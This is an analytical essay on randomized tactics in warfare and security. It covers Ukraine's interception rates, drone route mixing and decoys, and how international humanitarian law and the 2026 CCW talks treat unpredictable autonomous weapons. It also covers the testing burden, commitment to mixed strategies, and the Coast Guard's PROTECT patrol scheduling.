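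In October 2026, Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving 12 Patriot missiles a month from the United States and needed to stop about 150 ballistic missiles (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says*). If all 12 interceptors hit, Ukraine would stop 8% of the ballistic missiles. *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) put the actual rate for October at 7%. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's monthly totals include 8 interceptions of Russia's Iskander-M and the similar North Korean KN-23 in September (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September*, 2026) and 11 in October (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, 2026). With so few interceptors, the rate would have been very low even if the missiles had flown perfectly predictable paths.

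None of these accounts describes the maneuvers as random. If every missile turned at the same point, the turn would surprise a defender only while the rule stayed secret, and engineers could work it out and update the Patriot's software. If the missiles chose among several turns at random, knowing the rule would help the defender much less. The evidence from Ukraine suggests that an unexpected maneuver at the last moment can help, but it doesn't show how much randomness would add.

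Ukraine's uneven results may also make its defenses more useful than their average interception rate suggests. If a defense has a 37% chance of stopping each missile, independently of the others, an attacker who fires three has a 1 − 0.37³ ≈ 95% chance of landing at least one. If the defense instead stops every missile in 37% of attacks and none in the rest, that chance is 63% no matter how many missiles the attacker fires. RUSI thinks this matters little in Ukraine, where Russia has time to attack again. In a war with NATO, Russia would need to be sure of destroying certain targets early, and it could not be sure against a defense that occasionally stops everything.

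### Longer routes and confused friends

To move unpredictably, a weapon usually has to take some options that would otherwise be worse. RUSI notes that a steeper path reduces a missile's range. In the months before RUSI's analysis, Russia had been striking training sites mostly within 150–200 kilometers of territory it controlled, well inside the missile's reported range of about 500 kilometers. This is consistent with Russia giving up range for speed, though it may have chosen those targets for other reasons.

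Suppose route A is longer, and the drone's owner counts the extra time and fuel for each trip along it as the loss of a tenth of a drone. The drone takes A only 30% of the time, so this lowers the average value of the mix by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, from 0.45 to 0.42. The mix would still be better than always taking B unless the owner counted each trip along A as the loss of more than half a drone.

Coordination is a more serious problem. If two drones need to fly together but each draws its route separately, they will pick the same one only 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time. They could share one draw by radio, but an enemy might jam or intercept the message. If they instead carried the same list of routes, a captured drone would reveal the other's movements. Friendly gunners also need to know which route a drone will take, or they must hold fire along both. The B-52 crews over Hanoi faced a similar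 tradeoff, because dodging a missile meant leaving the formation whose jammers protected them.

Coordination gets harder with more machines. RAND's *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* identifies coordinating many small platforms as a critical need for future investment in mosaic warfare. Six small units can win at Blotto only if all six know which battlefield gets four of them. Random behavior also makes a machine harder to test, because a single trial shows only one of the things it might do.

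### When the opponent can see the draw

Conitzer points out that committing to a set of odds is different from making a random choice that the opponent sees before responding. In the second case, randomizing gains nothing, and for the drone it is harmful. If the defender can always see which route the drone has chosen and move the battery in time, the drone survives 10% of the time on A and 30% on B. The 30–70 mix then gives a survival rate of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24, less than the 0.30 from always taking B.

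Physical signs can give the choice away. A drone bound for the longer route might carry an extra fuel tank, leave from a different ramp or turn toward the route early. The mix is still better than always taking B as long as the defender spots fewer than about 71% of the choices in time. The owner can reduce the share spotted by preparing every flight the same way and making the draw as late as possible. A late turn leaves the defender little time to react, even if its sensors detect it at once.

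An enemy can also predict random behavior by working out how the random numbers were generated. Ordinary software produces numbers that look random by applying a fixed calculation to a starting number, called a seed. Anyone with the same software and seed gets the same sequence. Suppose a drone uses one seed to choose its daily routes for a month, and the seed is the time of day, in seconds, when someone switched the drone on. There are only 86,400 possible seeds. An enemy with a captured copy of the software could try them all and discard any that didn't match the routes the drone had already flown.

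A wrong seed has a 58% chance of matching the drone's route on any given day, just as two drones with separate draws agree 58% of the time. After 21 days, 86,400 × 0.58²¹ ≈ 1 wrong seed would be left alongside the right one, and the enemy could predict most of the remaining flights. The owner would see nothing wrong, because the drone would still take route A about 30% of the time. Generators designed for cryptography avoid this weakness if engineers set them up properly, because they start from unpredictable physical noise.

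### Hiding the real choice among false ones

When an owner can't conceal a drone's route, a decoy on the other route can restore the uncertainty. If the defender can't tell the two apart, seeing both doesn't help it, and the drone's chance of survival goes back up to 0.45. But the decoy has to be cheap. If it cost as much as a drone, the owner would do better to send two real drones, one on each route, which would get at least 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 drones through on average.

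AI could manage this kind of deception on a much larger scale. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary first published by War on the Rocks, proposed "fog of war machines", automated planners that make an enemy's information less reliable. It suggested, for example, adding signs of forgery to genuine radio traffic. Software that detects fakes needs real examples for comparison, and the enemy would no longer know which examples were real.

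RAND's Zachary Burdette and colleagues discussed the idea in January 2026 in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. According to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won*, an AI system would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops while satellites were not overhead. It would sometimes reveal real forces on purpose, so that an enemy who learned to ignore suspicious signals would ignore some true ones. Commanders have long used such tricks, but mostly in occasional operations that depended on talented amateurs, whereas software could run them continuously.

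Burdette and colleagues expect hiding to remain possible even against very capable AI. Their stronger argument is that no computer can analyze information that its sensors never collected. If a decoy matches a real drone in everything the sensors measure, more computing power won't tell them apart. They also argue that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. This argument is weaker because an enemy doesn't need a perfect solution in every case, and a good guess about where most of the tanks are may be enough.

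Decoys rarely pass for real drones for long. A defender who sees enough of them may find a small difference in how they fly or reflect radar, and can then ignore every decoy of that type. The owner's forces also need to know which drones are real, and every crew or computer that holds that information gives the enemy another place to look for it.

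## How unpredictable may a weapon be to its own commanders and under the law?

A commander who launches a drone that picks its route at random knows how likely each route is, but not which one the drone will take. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires commanders to judge in advance what an attack will do, so it limits how much they can leave to chance.

### Judging an attack before it happens

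Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to it, but many of its rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds every state.

Suppose a navy wants an autonomous vessel to sink a missile boat moored in a rival's harbor. The rule of distinction allows the navy to attack only military objectives, so someone has to judge whether the vessel can tell a missile boat from a ferry. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also bans weapons whose effects an attacker can't limit as its rules require. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander anticipates, so the commander has to estimate how likely the vessel is to sink the missile boat and how many dockworkers the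 explosion might kill.

The rule of precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to check the target and reduce harm to civilians, for example by attacking at night when the docks are empty. They must also cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive.

Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can't determine this if nobody can describe the weapon's effects.

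None of these rules requires certainty. Bombs scatter around their aim point, and commanders plan for that. At United Nations talks in 2026, Singapore's delegate said that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction, according to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The much older Hague Convention of 1907 on sea mines even allows a weapon that nobody can steer. It forbids free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Nobody can predict exactly where the current will carry such a mine, but the hour limit restricts how long it can do damage.

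### The Red Cross's proposed ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop this law, wants rules written specifically for autonomous weapons. In a position adopted in May 2021 and republished the next year, the ICRC (2022) recommended that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Its main reason was that the effects of such unpredictable weapons would be indiscriminate.

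The ICRC's reasoning starts with the person who activates an autonomous weapon. Unlike a soldier with a rifle, who chooses the target and the moment, this person supplies only a general description of targets, and the weapon later strikes whatever matches it. The ICRC (2019) had already argued that the consequences are unpredictable because the user is unsure exactly what the weapon will strike, when, and where. Machine learning makes the weapon still less predictable, since even the designers may be unable to explain why a system mistook one object for another.

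The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposes limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars.

### What governments have agreed to

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing to show that autonomous weapons will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". A weapon must also finish an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for input. The directive is an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it.

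Because this requirement covers "adaptive adversaries," regular behavior is not enough to meet it. For example, a vessel that always turns away at 500 meters would pass a test against a passive opponent but might fail one against an enemy that has learned to herd it.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has the support of more than 50 states but is not legally binding. Those states agree that they should test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses and be able to switch off systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". If engineers program a weapon to turn at random, those turns are intended, so the declaration doesn't obviously discourage them.

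Talks on an international agreement take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts mines and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. In January 2026, some participants complained that a draft lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

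The language was back in the July draft, which, as the ICRC describes it, banned the use of autonomous weapons when their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A separate paragraph required their operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

Several governments objected during the expert group's last week of talks, according to another United Nations transcript. The United States could accept the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but it opposed a new ban on something that existing law already forbids. It also denied that the law contains any abstract duty to understand a weapon. Russia's delegate thought terms such as predictability and explainability had no clear meaning. Türkiye objected to the chair deleting "adequately" before "predictable and reliable", and called absolute predictability unrealistic for systems that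 learn.

Pakistan gave the fullest defense of the paragraph. It argued that people can judge an attack by its anticipated effects only if the system is predictable, meaning they can anticipate how it will behave, and reliable, meaning it behaves that way consistently. It said traceability and explainability let investigators work out who was responsible if something goes wrong.

The American objection is strong against the ban, because Additional Protocol I already outlaws weapons whose effects nobody can limit. But the separate paragraph could still add something, for the reason Pakistan gave: a commander can unknowingly break the existing rules if nobody has first found out how the weapon behaves. Türkiye was also right about "adequately", since the law has never required perfect foresight of any weapon.

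The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, its chair later told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference (United Nations transcript). AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gave the number of countries as 128. The report lists elements for a possible future instrument, and Türkiye said it would join the consensus on the understanding that these elements created no new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report understated governments' progress but was enough of a basis for negotiating a treaty.

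The review conference in November did not open those negotiations, although a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the plan was weakened during the last night. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 in the morning the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had also been removed. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold favors a treaty and calls the September report heavily watered down. The ICRC (2026) also regretted that the conference had set no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

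No treaty bans unpredictable autonomous weapons by name, but a commander who wants to use random tactics still has to comply with the existing rules on attacks.

### Would a ban forbid random tactics?

A drone can randomize how it attacks or what it hits. If it chooses between two routes at random but strikes the same radar either way, its commander can't predict its path but knows what it will destroy. The commander also knows this if the drone randomizes its departure time, or the order in which it attacks three radars the commander has approved. But if it picks a target at random from the vehicles on a road, the commander can't predict who will die.

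The ICRC's proposal and the existing rules both concern a weapon's effects, so only the drone that picks vehicles at random clearly breaks them. At the 2026 talks, the ICRC explained that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A commander who has approved every route and target can control the effects without knowing which route the drone will randomly pick.

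A random effect can be unlawful even when the commander knows the odds. If a commander knows that exactly one vehicle in ten on the road is an ambulance, an attack on a randomly chosen vehicle is still indiscriminate, because the commander has not directed it at a military objective.

Careless drafting could still outlaw random tactics accidentally. During the last week of talks, the chair proposed that both the operation and the effects of an autonomous weapon should be predictable. Read strictly, the requirement for predictable operation would forbid a drone from choosing its route at random. The ICRC describes the July draft more narrowly, as requiring that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable. That requirement would cover a drone's choice of which radar to attack first, but not its choice of route.

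A better rule would require that the user can foresee the limits of what the weapon will do. A drone that chooses routes at random can meet this standard. It can even be technically predictable, meaning that it performs as it did in tests, if it keeps to the approved routes and uses them in the tested proportions.

### When the draw changes who is at risk

Means and effects are hard to separate because a different path or hour can put different people in danger. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A drone that strikes the bus at a random hour might kill soldiers at nine o'clock or schoolchildren at ten, unless it can check the target again just before it fires. Random timing doesn't create this problem with a warship, which is a military target whenever the drone arrives.

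Choosing routes at random raises a similar problem. Suppose a drone has a 1 in 100 chance of drawing a route over a city, where the flight would kill 20 civilians on average, and its other routes endanger nobody. Once the drone draws the city route, the expected toll is 20 deaths, even though the average over all draws is only 0.2, which might seem acceptable for an important target. If 20 expected deaths would be excessive, a commander who learned of the draw would have to cancel the flight, and shouldn't be able to avoid this duty by arranging not to know. The law is therefore best read as requiring every option to be lawful on its own before a commander includes it in the draw.

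It is harder to decide what to do when two routes are both proportionate but one is more dangerous to civilians. Take the earlier example of a drone that does best by choosing route A 30% of the time and route B 70% of the time. Suppose that route B now passes over villages, so a flight along it kills 0.03 civilians on average, compared with 0.01 on route A. A commander who cares only about the danger of each flight would always choose A. But a defender who expected this would shoot down nine drones in ten, and the commander would have to send more of them to destroy the target. If every drone that survives succeeds, the figures are:

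| Plan, against a defender who knows it | Chance of success per flight | Expected civilian deaths per flight | Expected civilian deaths per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Always B | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.10 |
| A 30%, B 70% | 0.45 | 0.024 | 0.053 |

In this case, randomizing roughly halves the number of civilians killed for each target destroyed. A commander could reasonably defend it as a precaution, even though it endangers villagers whom a drone on route A would not have flown over.

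The answer changes if the defender guards B every night out of habit. A drone that always takes A then succeeds 80% of the time and causes an average of 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125 civilian deaths per success. Choosing the route at random would kill about four times as many civilians per success and succeed less often. A commander who uses random routes therefore needs evidence that the enemy would exploit a fixed one.

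The protocol is stricter about choosing between targets. If attacks on several military objectives would bring a similar advantage, the commander must choose the one that puts civilians in the least danger. A weapon may therefore choose randomly only among targets where the danger to civilians is about equal. For example, a drone could choose randomly between two isolated radars, but not between an isolated radar and one beside a hospital.

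### How many trials are enough?

To judge each option in advance, a commander needs evidence of how often the weapon fails. If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, it will pass n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p need this probability to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

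By the statisticians' rule of three, a navy needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. If it plans a test that allows one failure, it needs about 4,700 trials.

At 20 trials a day, 3,000 trials take five months. If engineers then change the software, the old results may no longer apply. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters is also not especially safe, because 20 vessels that each meet ten other ships a day would together have one failure every five days on average.

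When a machine chooses at random, its rare options get few trials. If a drone uses one of its routes on 1% of flights, it will fly that route only about 30 times in 3,000 trials. Even if all 30 flights succeed, testers can conclude only that the failure rate on that route is below about 10%. The drone could perform very well on average and still be dangerous whenever it takes that route. Each option has to be lawful on its own, so testers need to assess each one separately rather than rely on the average.

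The number of possible plans also grows quickly with each added choice. A drone with three routes, four departure times and three radars to attack in any order has 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 possible plans. Testing each one 3,000 times would take 216,000 trials. Engineers could reduce the number of trials by showing that some choices don't affect one another, for instance that the drone recognizes a radar equally well at every hour. They could also add a small, separately tested program that stops the drone from going outside set limits.

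Simulations make so many trials practical, but they are useful only if they resemble the places where the weapon will fight. At the governments' 2026 talks, the chair wanted language that confined testing to simulations, so that no battlefield would become a testing ground. But one delegation wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to a United Nations transcript.

Networks of weapons and sensors are harder still to test. The September report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that such a combination can change with the circumstances. Different sensors may find targets on different days, so reviewers may not know in advance which weapon to assess.

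The rule of three also assumes that combat will present the same mix of situations as the tests, but an enemy will look for situations the testers missed. The Go program KataGo could have passed thousands of trials against ordinary players and still lost to the attacker trained against it. A navy that wants its vessels to work against adaptive adversaries therefore also needs testers who try to defeat the vessels, and no fixed number of trials can show that these testers have found every weakness.

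### Whether pilots trust the machine

Commanders and crews also have to decide how far to rely on the weapon. DARPA has studied this with AI-flown fighter aircraft. In August 2020, a program built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It made aggressive head-on gun attacks that Air Force rules forbid in training because of the risk of collision. Such attacks may surprise an enemy, but they would also alarm a human pilot flying alongside.

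DARPA and the Air Force then put AI in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were aboard but never had to take over during the fights. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft in May 2024 and said afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. His confidence is weak evidence about how commanders would behave, since he led the service developing the technology and made one flight with a safety pilot.

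Troops who depend on aircraft for protection have been more cautious. The political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans who direct air strikes from the ground. Respondents tended to prefer crewed aircraft to remotely piloted ones, especially when friendly troops were close to the enemy. This suggests that people may distrust an uncrewed aircraft even when a human, not AI, controls it.

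Too much trust is also dangerous, as the 2003 attack on a British aircraft by an American missile defense system showed. A commander's trust needs to rise and fall with how well the machine works.

Random behavior makes this harder. A commander can tell from a single flight along route A that something is wrong if the drone is supposed to take route B every time, but not if it is supposed to take A 30% of the time. If a software fault raised that figure to 50%, a commander who only watches the routes would need about 40 flights to have an 80% chance of noticing, using a test with a false alarm rate below 5%.

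Engineers can shorten this delay by having the drone record each draw before it acts. If it drew B but flew A, the fault is visible after one flight. The record would also help accident investigators tell whether the drone had followed an approved choice.

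## Can a force announce how it behaves and still hide its next move?

A navy whose drones choose routes at random could publish the odds and keep each day's choice secret. For example, it might announce that a drone takes route A 30% of the time and route B 70% of the time. Game theorists call this commitment to a mixed strategy, because the navy visibly binds itself to a set of odds before the other side chooses.

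In the earlier route example, the drone can publish its odds of taking each route without reducing its chance of survival. That chance is 0.45 whichever route the defender guards, so reading the announcement doesn't help the defender. Conitzer illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Announcing "rock" is a mistake, but a player who announces that she will choose among all three with equal probability gives her opponent no advantage.

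Keeping the odds of each move secret can still help if the opponent might respond badly by mistake. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) describes a small zero-sum game that is worth 0.5 to a player whose opponent knows the odds exactly. If the opponent has seen only one earlier move and assumes it is typical, the player averages 0.75, because half the time the opponent picks a response that suits the player. This advantage shrinks exponentially as the opponent sees more moves, so a navy that expects a rival to watch it for months gives up little by publishing its odds.

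But a force gains nothing by publishing how it behaves in a zero-sum game either, at least against a competent opponent. Publishing can help only if the two sides share an interest, such as avoiding a clash.

### A promise that keeps a rival away

In this example, a patrol vessel guards disputed water. Each day it can either position itself to intercept intruders or save fuel by watching from a distance. The rival decides whether to send in a boat to probe or stay away, without knowing the patrol's choice. Each cell below gives the patrol's payoff first, then the rival's.

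| | Rival stays away | Rival probes |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol watches | 0, 0 | −10, +4 |
| Patrol intercepts | −1, 0 | −4, −6 |

The two sides' interests partly overlap, because both prefer a quiet day to an interception. But no fixed pair of choices lasts. If the rival stays away, the patrol saves 1 by watching. Once the patrol only watches, the rival gains by probing. The patrol then starts intercepting, the rival stays away, and the cycle repeats.

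If neither side can commit, the game settles only when both randomize. Let x be the chance that the patrol intercepts. The rival's expected payoff from probing is

4(1 − x) − 6x = 4 − 10x

which is zero at x = 0.4. If y is the chance that the rival probes, the patrol expects −10y from watching and −(1 − y) − 4y = −1 − 3y from intercepting. These are equal at y = 1/7. So the patrol intercepts 40% of the time, the rival probes one day in seven, and the patrol loses an average of 10/7 ≈ 1.43 a day.

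Now the patrol promises to intercept on 50% of days, and the rival believes it. A probe would be worth 4 − 5 = −1 to the rival, so it stays away. The patrol loses only 0.5 a day on average, from taking up its position. Always intercepting would also keep the rival away, but the patrol would lose twice as much. The rival still averages zero, as it did without the promise.

The patrol intercepts only slightly more often than it did without the promise. It gains mainly by giving up the freedom to stop intercepting once the rival has gone away. Conitzer points out that stating a plan doesn't work if the other side expects the speaker to back out. On every quiet day, the patrol has a reason to watch instead of intercepting. Like other commitments, the promise therefore works only if the rival believes the patrol will keep it.

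In a Stackelberg game, one player commits and the other then responds. Inspectors who can't check everything face a similar problem, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) analyzes how an inspector can take the lead by announcing a strategy and committing to it.

The patrol still has to hide each day's choice. A rival that learned the choice every morning would probe only on days when the patrol watched, and the patrol would lose an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 a day. As in the route example, a fixed plan would then do better, because a patrol that intercepted every day would lose only 1 a day.

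### Why the cheapest promise is fragile

Since interceptions cost money, the patrol wants to promise as few as possible. Promises of 45% and 41% both keep the rival away, at costs of 0.45 and 0.41 a day. At exactly 40%, a probe is worth zero to the rival, the same as staying away. The standard theory assumes that an indifferent player does whatever suits the player who committed, which makes 40% the best promise. But the rival would lose nothing by probing, and the probe would cost the patrol 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 instead of 0.4.

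Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this problem is the norm for random commitments. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the other side has an equally good response that leaves the committed player worse off. For almost all payoffs, there is exactly one optimal commitment, and it is either a single fixed action, which is stable, or a random mix, which is unstable. "Almost all" means that if every payoff were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exception would be zero.

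In the patrol example, as long as the rival strictly prefers to stay away, the patrol can change its odds slightly without changing the rival's behavior, and shifting them in one direction saves money. The patrol can keep shifting them that way until it always takes the same action or the rival is about to switch. So if the best commitment is a true mix of actions, it must lie at a point where the rival is indifferent. Only a coincidence in the payoffs would make the patrol indifferent there too.

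Zero-sum games are an exception, because one side's loss is the other's gain. If the defender does equally well guarding either of the two routes, the drone's owner also does equally well whichever one the defender guards. The owner can therefore safely publish the exact 30–70 mix, but the patrol can't safely promise exactly 40%.

Bulinski and colleagues also show that the possible loss is rarely tiny. If the committed player's payoffs are equally likely to be anywhere from −W to W, the chance that an optimal mix risks a loss of at most Δ is no more than proportional to Δ/W. Real payoffs aren't drawn at random, so we can't use the theorem to predict how often navies will face this problem. But any force that cuts a burdensome precaution to the minimum that deters will be close to a switching point.

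### How large a margin?

The patrol can protect itself by promising more interceptions than it strictly needs. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, suggest a way to choose the margin. They assume that the rival might choose any action that falls short of its best payoff by less than some amount δ, and that it will choose whichever of these actions hurts the committed player most. In the patrol example, a probe must then be worse for the rival than staying away by at least δ:

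10x − 4 ≥ δ, so x ≥ 0.4 + δ/10

For δ = 1, this gives the 50% promise. Gan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the loss from such a margin shrinks at least in proportion to δ when δ is small, whatever causes the rival's errors. But in games with many options, even approximating the best robust odds is NP-hard.

The patrol needs a margin partly because it may misjudge the rival. If an unopposed probe is worth 6 to the rival instead of 4, the rival's expected payoff from probing is 6 − 12x, and the switching point rises to 50%, leaving no margin in the 50% promise. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) points out that the side that commits needs to know the other side's payoffs to choose its odds, while the side that responds only needs to know those odds.

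A rival may also trust what it has seen more than what the patrol announces. Muthukumar and Sahai study an opponent who sees a limited number of past moves and takes the frequency of each move as its true probability. Suppose the rival has watched the patrol on 20 days, and probes if the patrol intercepted on fewer than 8 of them. The table shows how the patrol does at different interception rates.

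| Patrol's true interception rate | Chance that the rival decides to probe | Patrol's average loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 13% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2% | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

Against this rival, committing to intercept 50% of the time is barely better than making no commitment. The patrol does best at a rate between 60% and 70%.

More observation helps a patrol that intercepts more often than the rival's cutoff. If the rival has watched for 100 days and still uses a 40% cutoff, a patrol that intercepts 50% of the time faces less than a 2% chance of a probe and loses about 0.6 a day. But a patrol that intercepts exactly 40% of the time gains nothing from the extra 80 days, because the rival still has a 46% chance of seeing too few interceptions. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that in games with this kind of sudden drop, the theoretically best mix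 falls short of its theoretical payoff even as the number of observations grows without limit.

Their remedy is to move the odds slightly away from the switching point, by a smaller margin when the opponent has seen more. In simulations of randomly generated security games with five targets, these adjusted odds did much better on average than the theoretical optimum.

### Randomized patrols in Boston

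Some security forces already use schedules based on this theory. From August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program called ARMOR to decide where to place road checkpoints and when to patrol the terminals with dogs. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, report that the police noticed a significant increase in gun and drug seizures and kept using ARMOR for another ten years. But attacks on airports are so rare that nobody could measure whether it prevented any.

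The US Coast Guard faced a similar problem because it has too few boats to guard every target in a port at once. In April 2011, it began scheduling patrols in Boston with PROTECT, a program that ARMOR's developers at the University of Southern California had built with Coast Guard staff. An, Shieh and colleagues explain in *PROTECT* that the program assumes attackers will watch the patrols and learn the odds of each one, but not which comes next.

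PROTECT divides the port into nine areas. Each patrol starts at the base, visits some of the areas and returns within a time limit. In each area the crew may simply pass through or may spend longer on a more effective activity. If an attacker strikes a target that the patrol covers, the Coast Guard's expected payoff is

G = A × R + (1 − A) × P

where A is the chance that the patrol's activity stops the attack, R is the reward if it does and P is the penalty if it doesn't. In one example, A = 0.5, R = 150 and P = −50, so G = 50. Risk analysts estimated the rewards and penalties for real targets from the likely economic damage and loss of life.

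The program doesn't assume that attackers always choose the best target. If Uᵢ is an attacker's expected payoff from striking target i, the chance of choosing that target is

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

At λ = 0 the attacker picks a target at random, and at very high values the attacker almost always picks the best one. Coast Guard experts suggested considering a broad range of values, and the developers chose 1.5. In simulations where crews covered some targets less often than planned, PROTECT's schedule led to smaller losses than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

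An and colleagues also modeled the problem as a zero-sum game, mainly for simplicity. The fragility that Bulinski and colleagues found doesn't arise in a zero-sum game. But the assumption may be wrong. ARMOR's developers had avoided it because an attacker might welcome the publicity from even a failed attack.

Patrol records show that before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and crews visited valuable areas often on some days and rarely on others. Afterwards the weekly pattern disappeared, and crews visited the more valuable areas steadily.

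It is less clear whether the new schedules deterred anyone. The Coast Guard had a team assess the port as al-Qaeda or its affiliates might, and the team judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began reporting illicit activity, which they had not documented before, although they had no additional boats. But the team belonged to the Coast Guard, and An and colleagues, some of whom also worked there, give no figures for its judgment. The team had also given crews better guidance on how to patrol, so the new schedules may not explain all of the improvement. No one compared the port with one that kept its old schedule.

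PROTECT's developers also compared it with a defender who chose among patrols with equal probability. In simulations based on Boston, this defender did well only against attackers who also chose targets at random. As the attackers became more rational, the defender's results quickly became very poor.

### Crews who doubted the schedule

Some PROTECT users suspected that it wasn't random. One complained that it kept sending boats to the same area. The developers found that this area was worth about ten times as much as the rarely visited ones, so it made sense for the program to send boats there more often.

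The user also noticed that no patrol in a 60-day test started at 4:00 a.m. or 4:00 p.m. If a program spreads 60 patrols at random over 24 starting hours, the chance that it never picks a particular hour is (23/24)⁶⁰ ≈ 8%. On average, about two of the 24 hours will go unused, as happened in this test. The developers had to prepare a briefing on probability for people without technical training.

Crews were happier with the schedule and found it easy to follow, according to Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*. It came 60 days at a time, so they could plan rest, training and boat maintenance around it. But anyone who stole the schedule would know every draw for the next two months.

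Crews also have to carry out the plan. When some of the same researchers designed random ticket inspections for the Los Angeles rail system, late trains and medical emergencies kept officers from following their schedules. In the patrol example, if breakdowns and rescues canceled a quarter of the planned interceptions, the actual rate would be 37.5% instead of the promised 50%, low enough to make probing worthwhile.

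Over 21 days in 2013, officers using rail schedules rebuilt to allow for interruptions caught significantly more fare evaders than officers using the usual approach. This is better evidence than the Boston trial because it had a comparison group, but a rival navy would be much more determined than fare evaders.

### Is the Coast Guard still using PROTECT?

It is unclear whether any port still uses PROTECT. The U.S. Coast Guard's website still states that its Boston station "continues using PROTECT", but the same wording appeared in its *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012). Teamcore, the developers' research group, reported in November 2013 that the Coast Guard had tested the system in Boston and New York. Perrault and colleagues (2020) wrote that a version for protecting ferries had run in New York, Boston and Houston, but they described it in the past tense, while saying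 that a related program for scheduling armed marshals on flights was still in use.

The Coast Guard's use of PROTECT did not test what happens when a force publishes its odds. Attackers had to learn the odds by watching, and some might not bother. Korzhyk and colleagues found that in a large class of security games, the best odds against attackers who have watched the defender are also a sound choice against attackers who don't know the odds. The result often fails when an attacker can strike several targets at once, as a navy usually can.

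### Checking the odds

A rival that hears a promise of 50% will want to know whether the patrol is keeping it. Suppose the patrol actually intercepts only 30% of the time, which would make probing worthwhile. The rival could count interceptions and reject the promise if there were too few. If it accepts a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest patrol and wants an 80% chance of catching the dishonest one, it needs to observe about

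n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.3 × 0.7)) / (0.5 − 0.3)]² ≈ 37

encounters. The number depends heavily on how far the patrol departs from its promise. Telling 50% from 40% takes about 153 encounters. If the patrol never intercepts at all, five encounters are enough, because an honest patrol would watch five times in a row only about 3% of the time.

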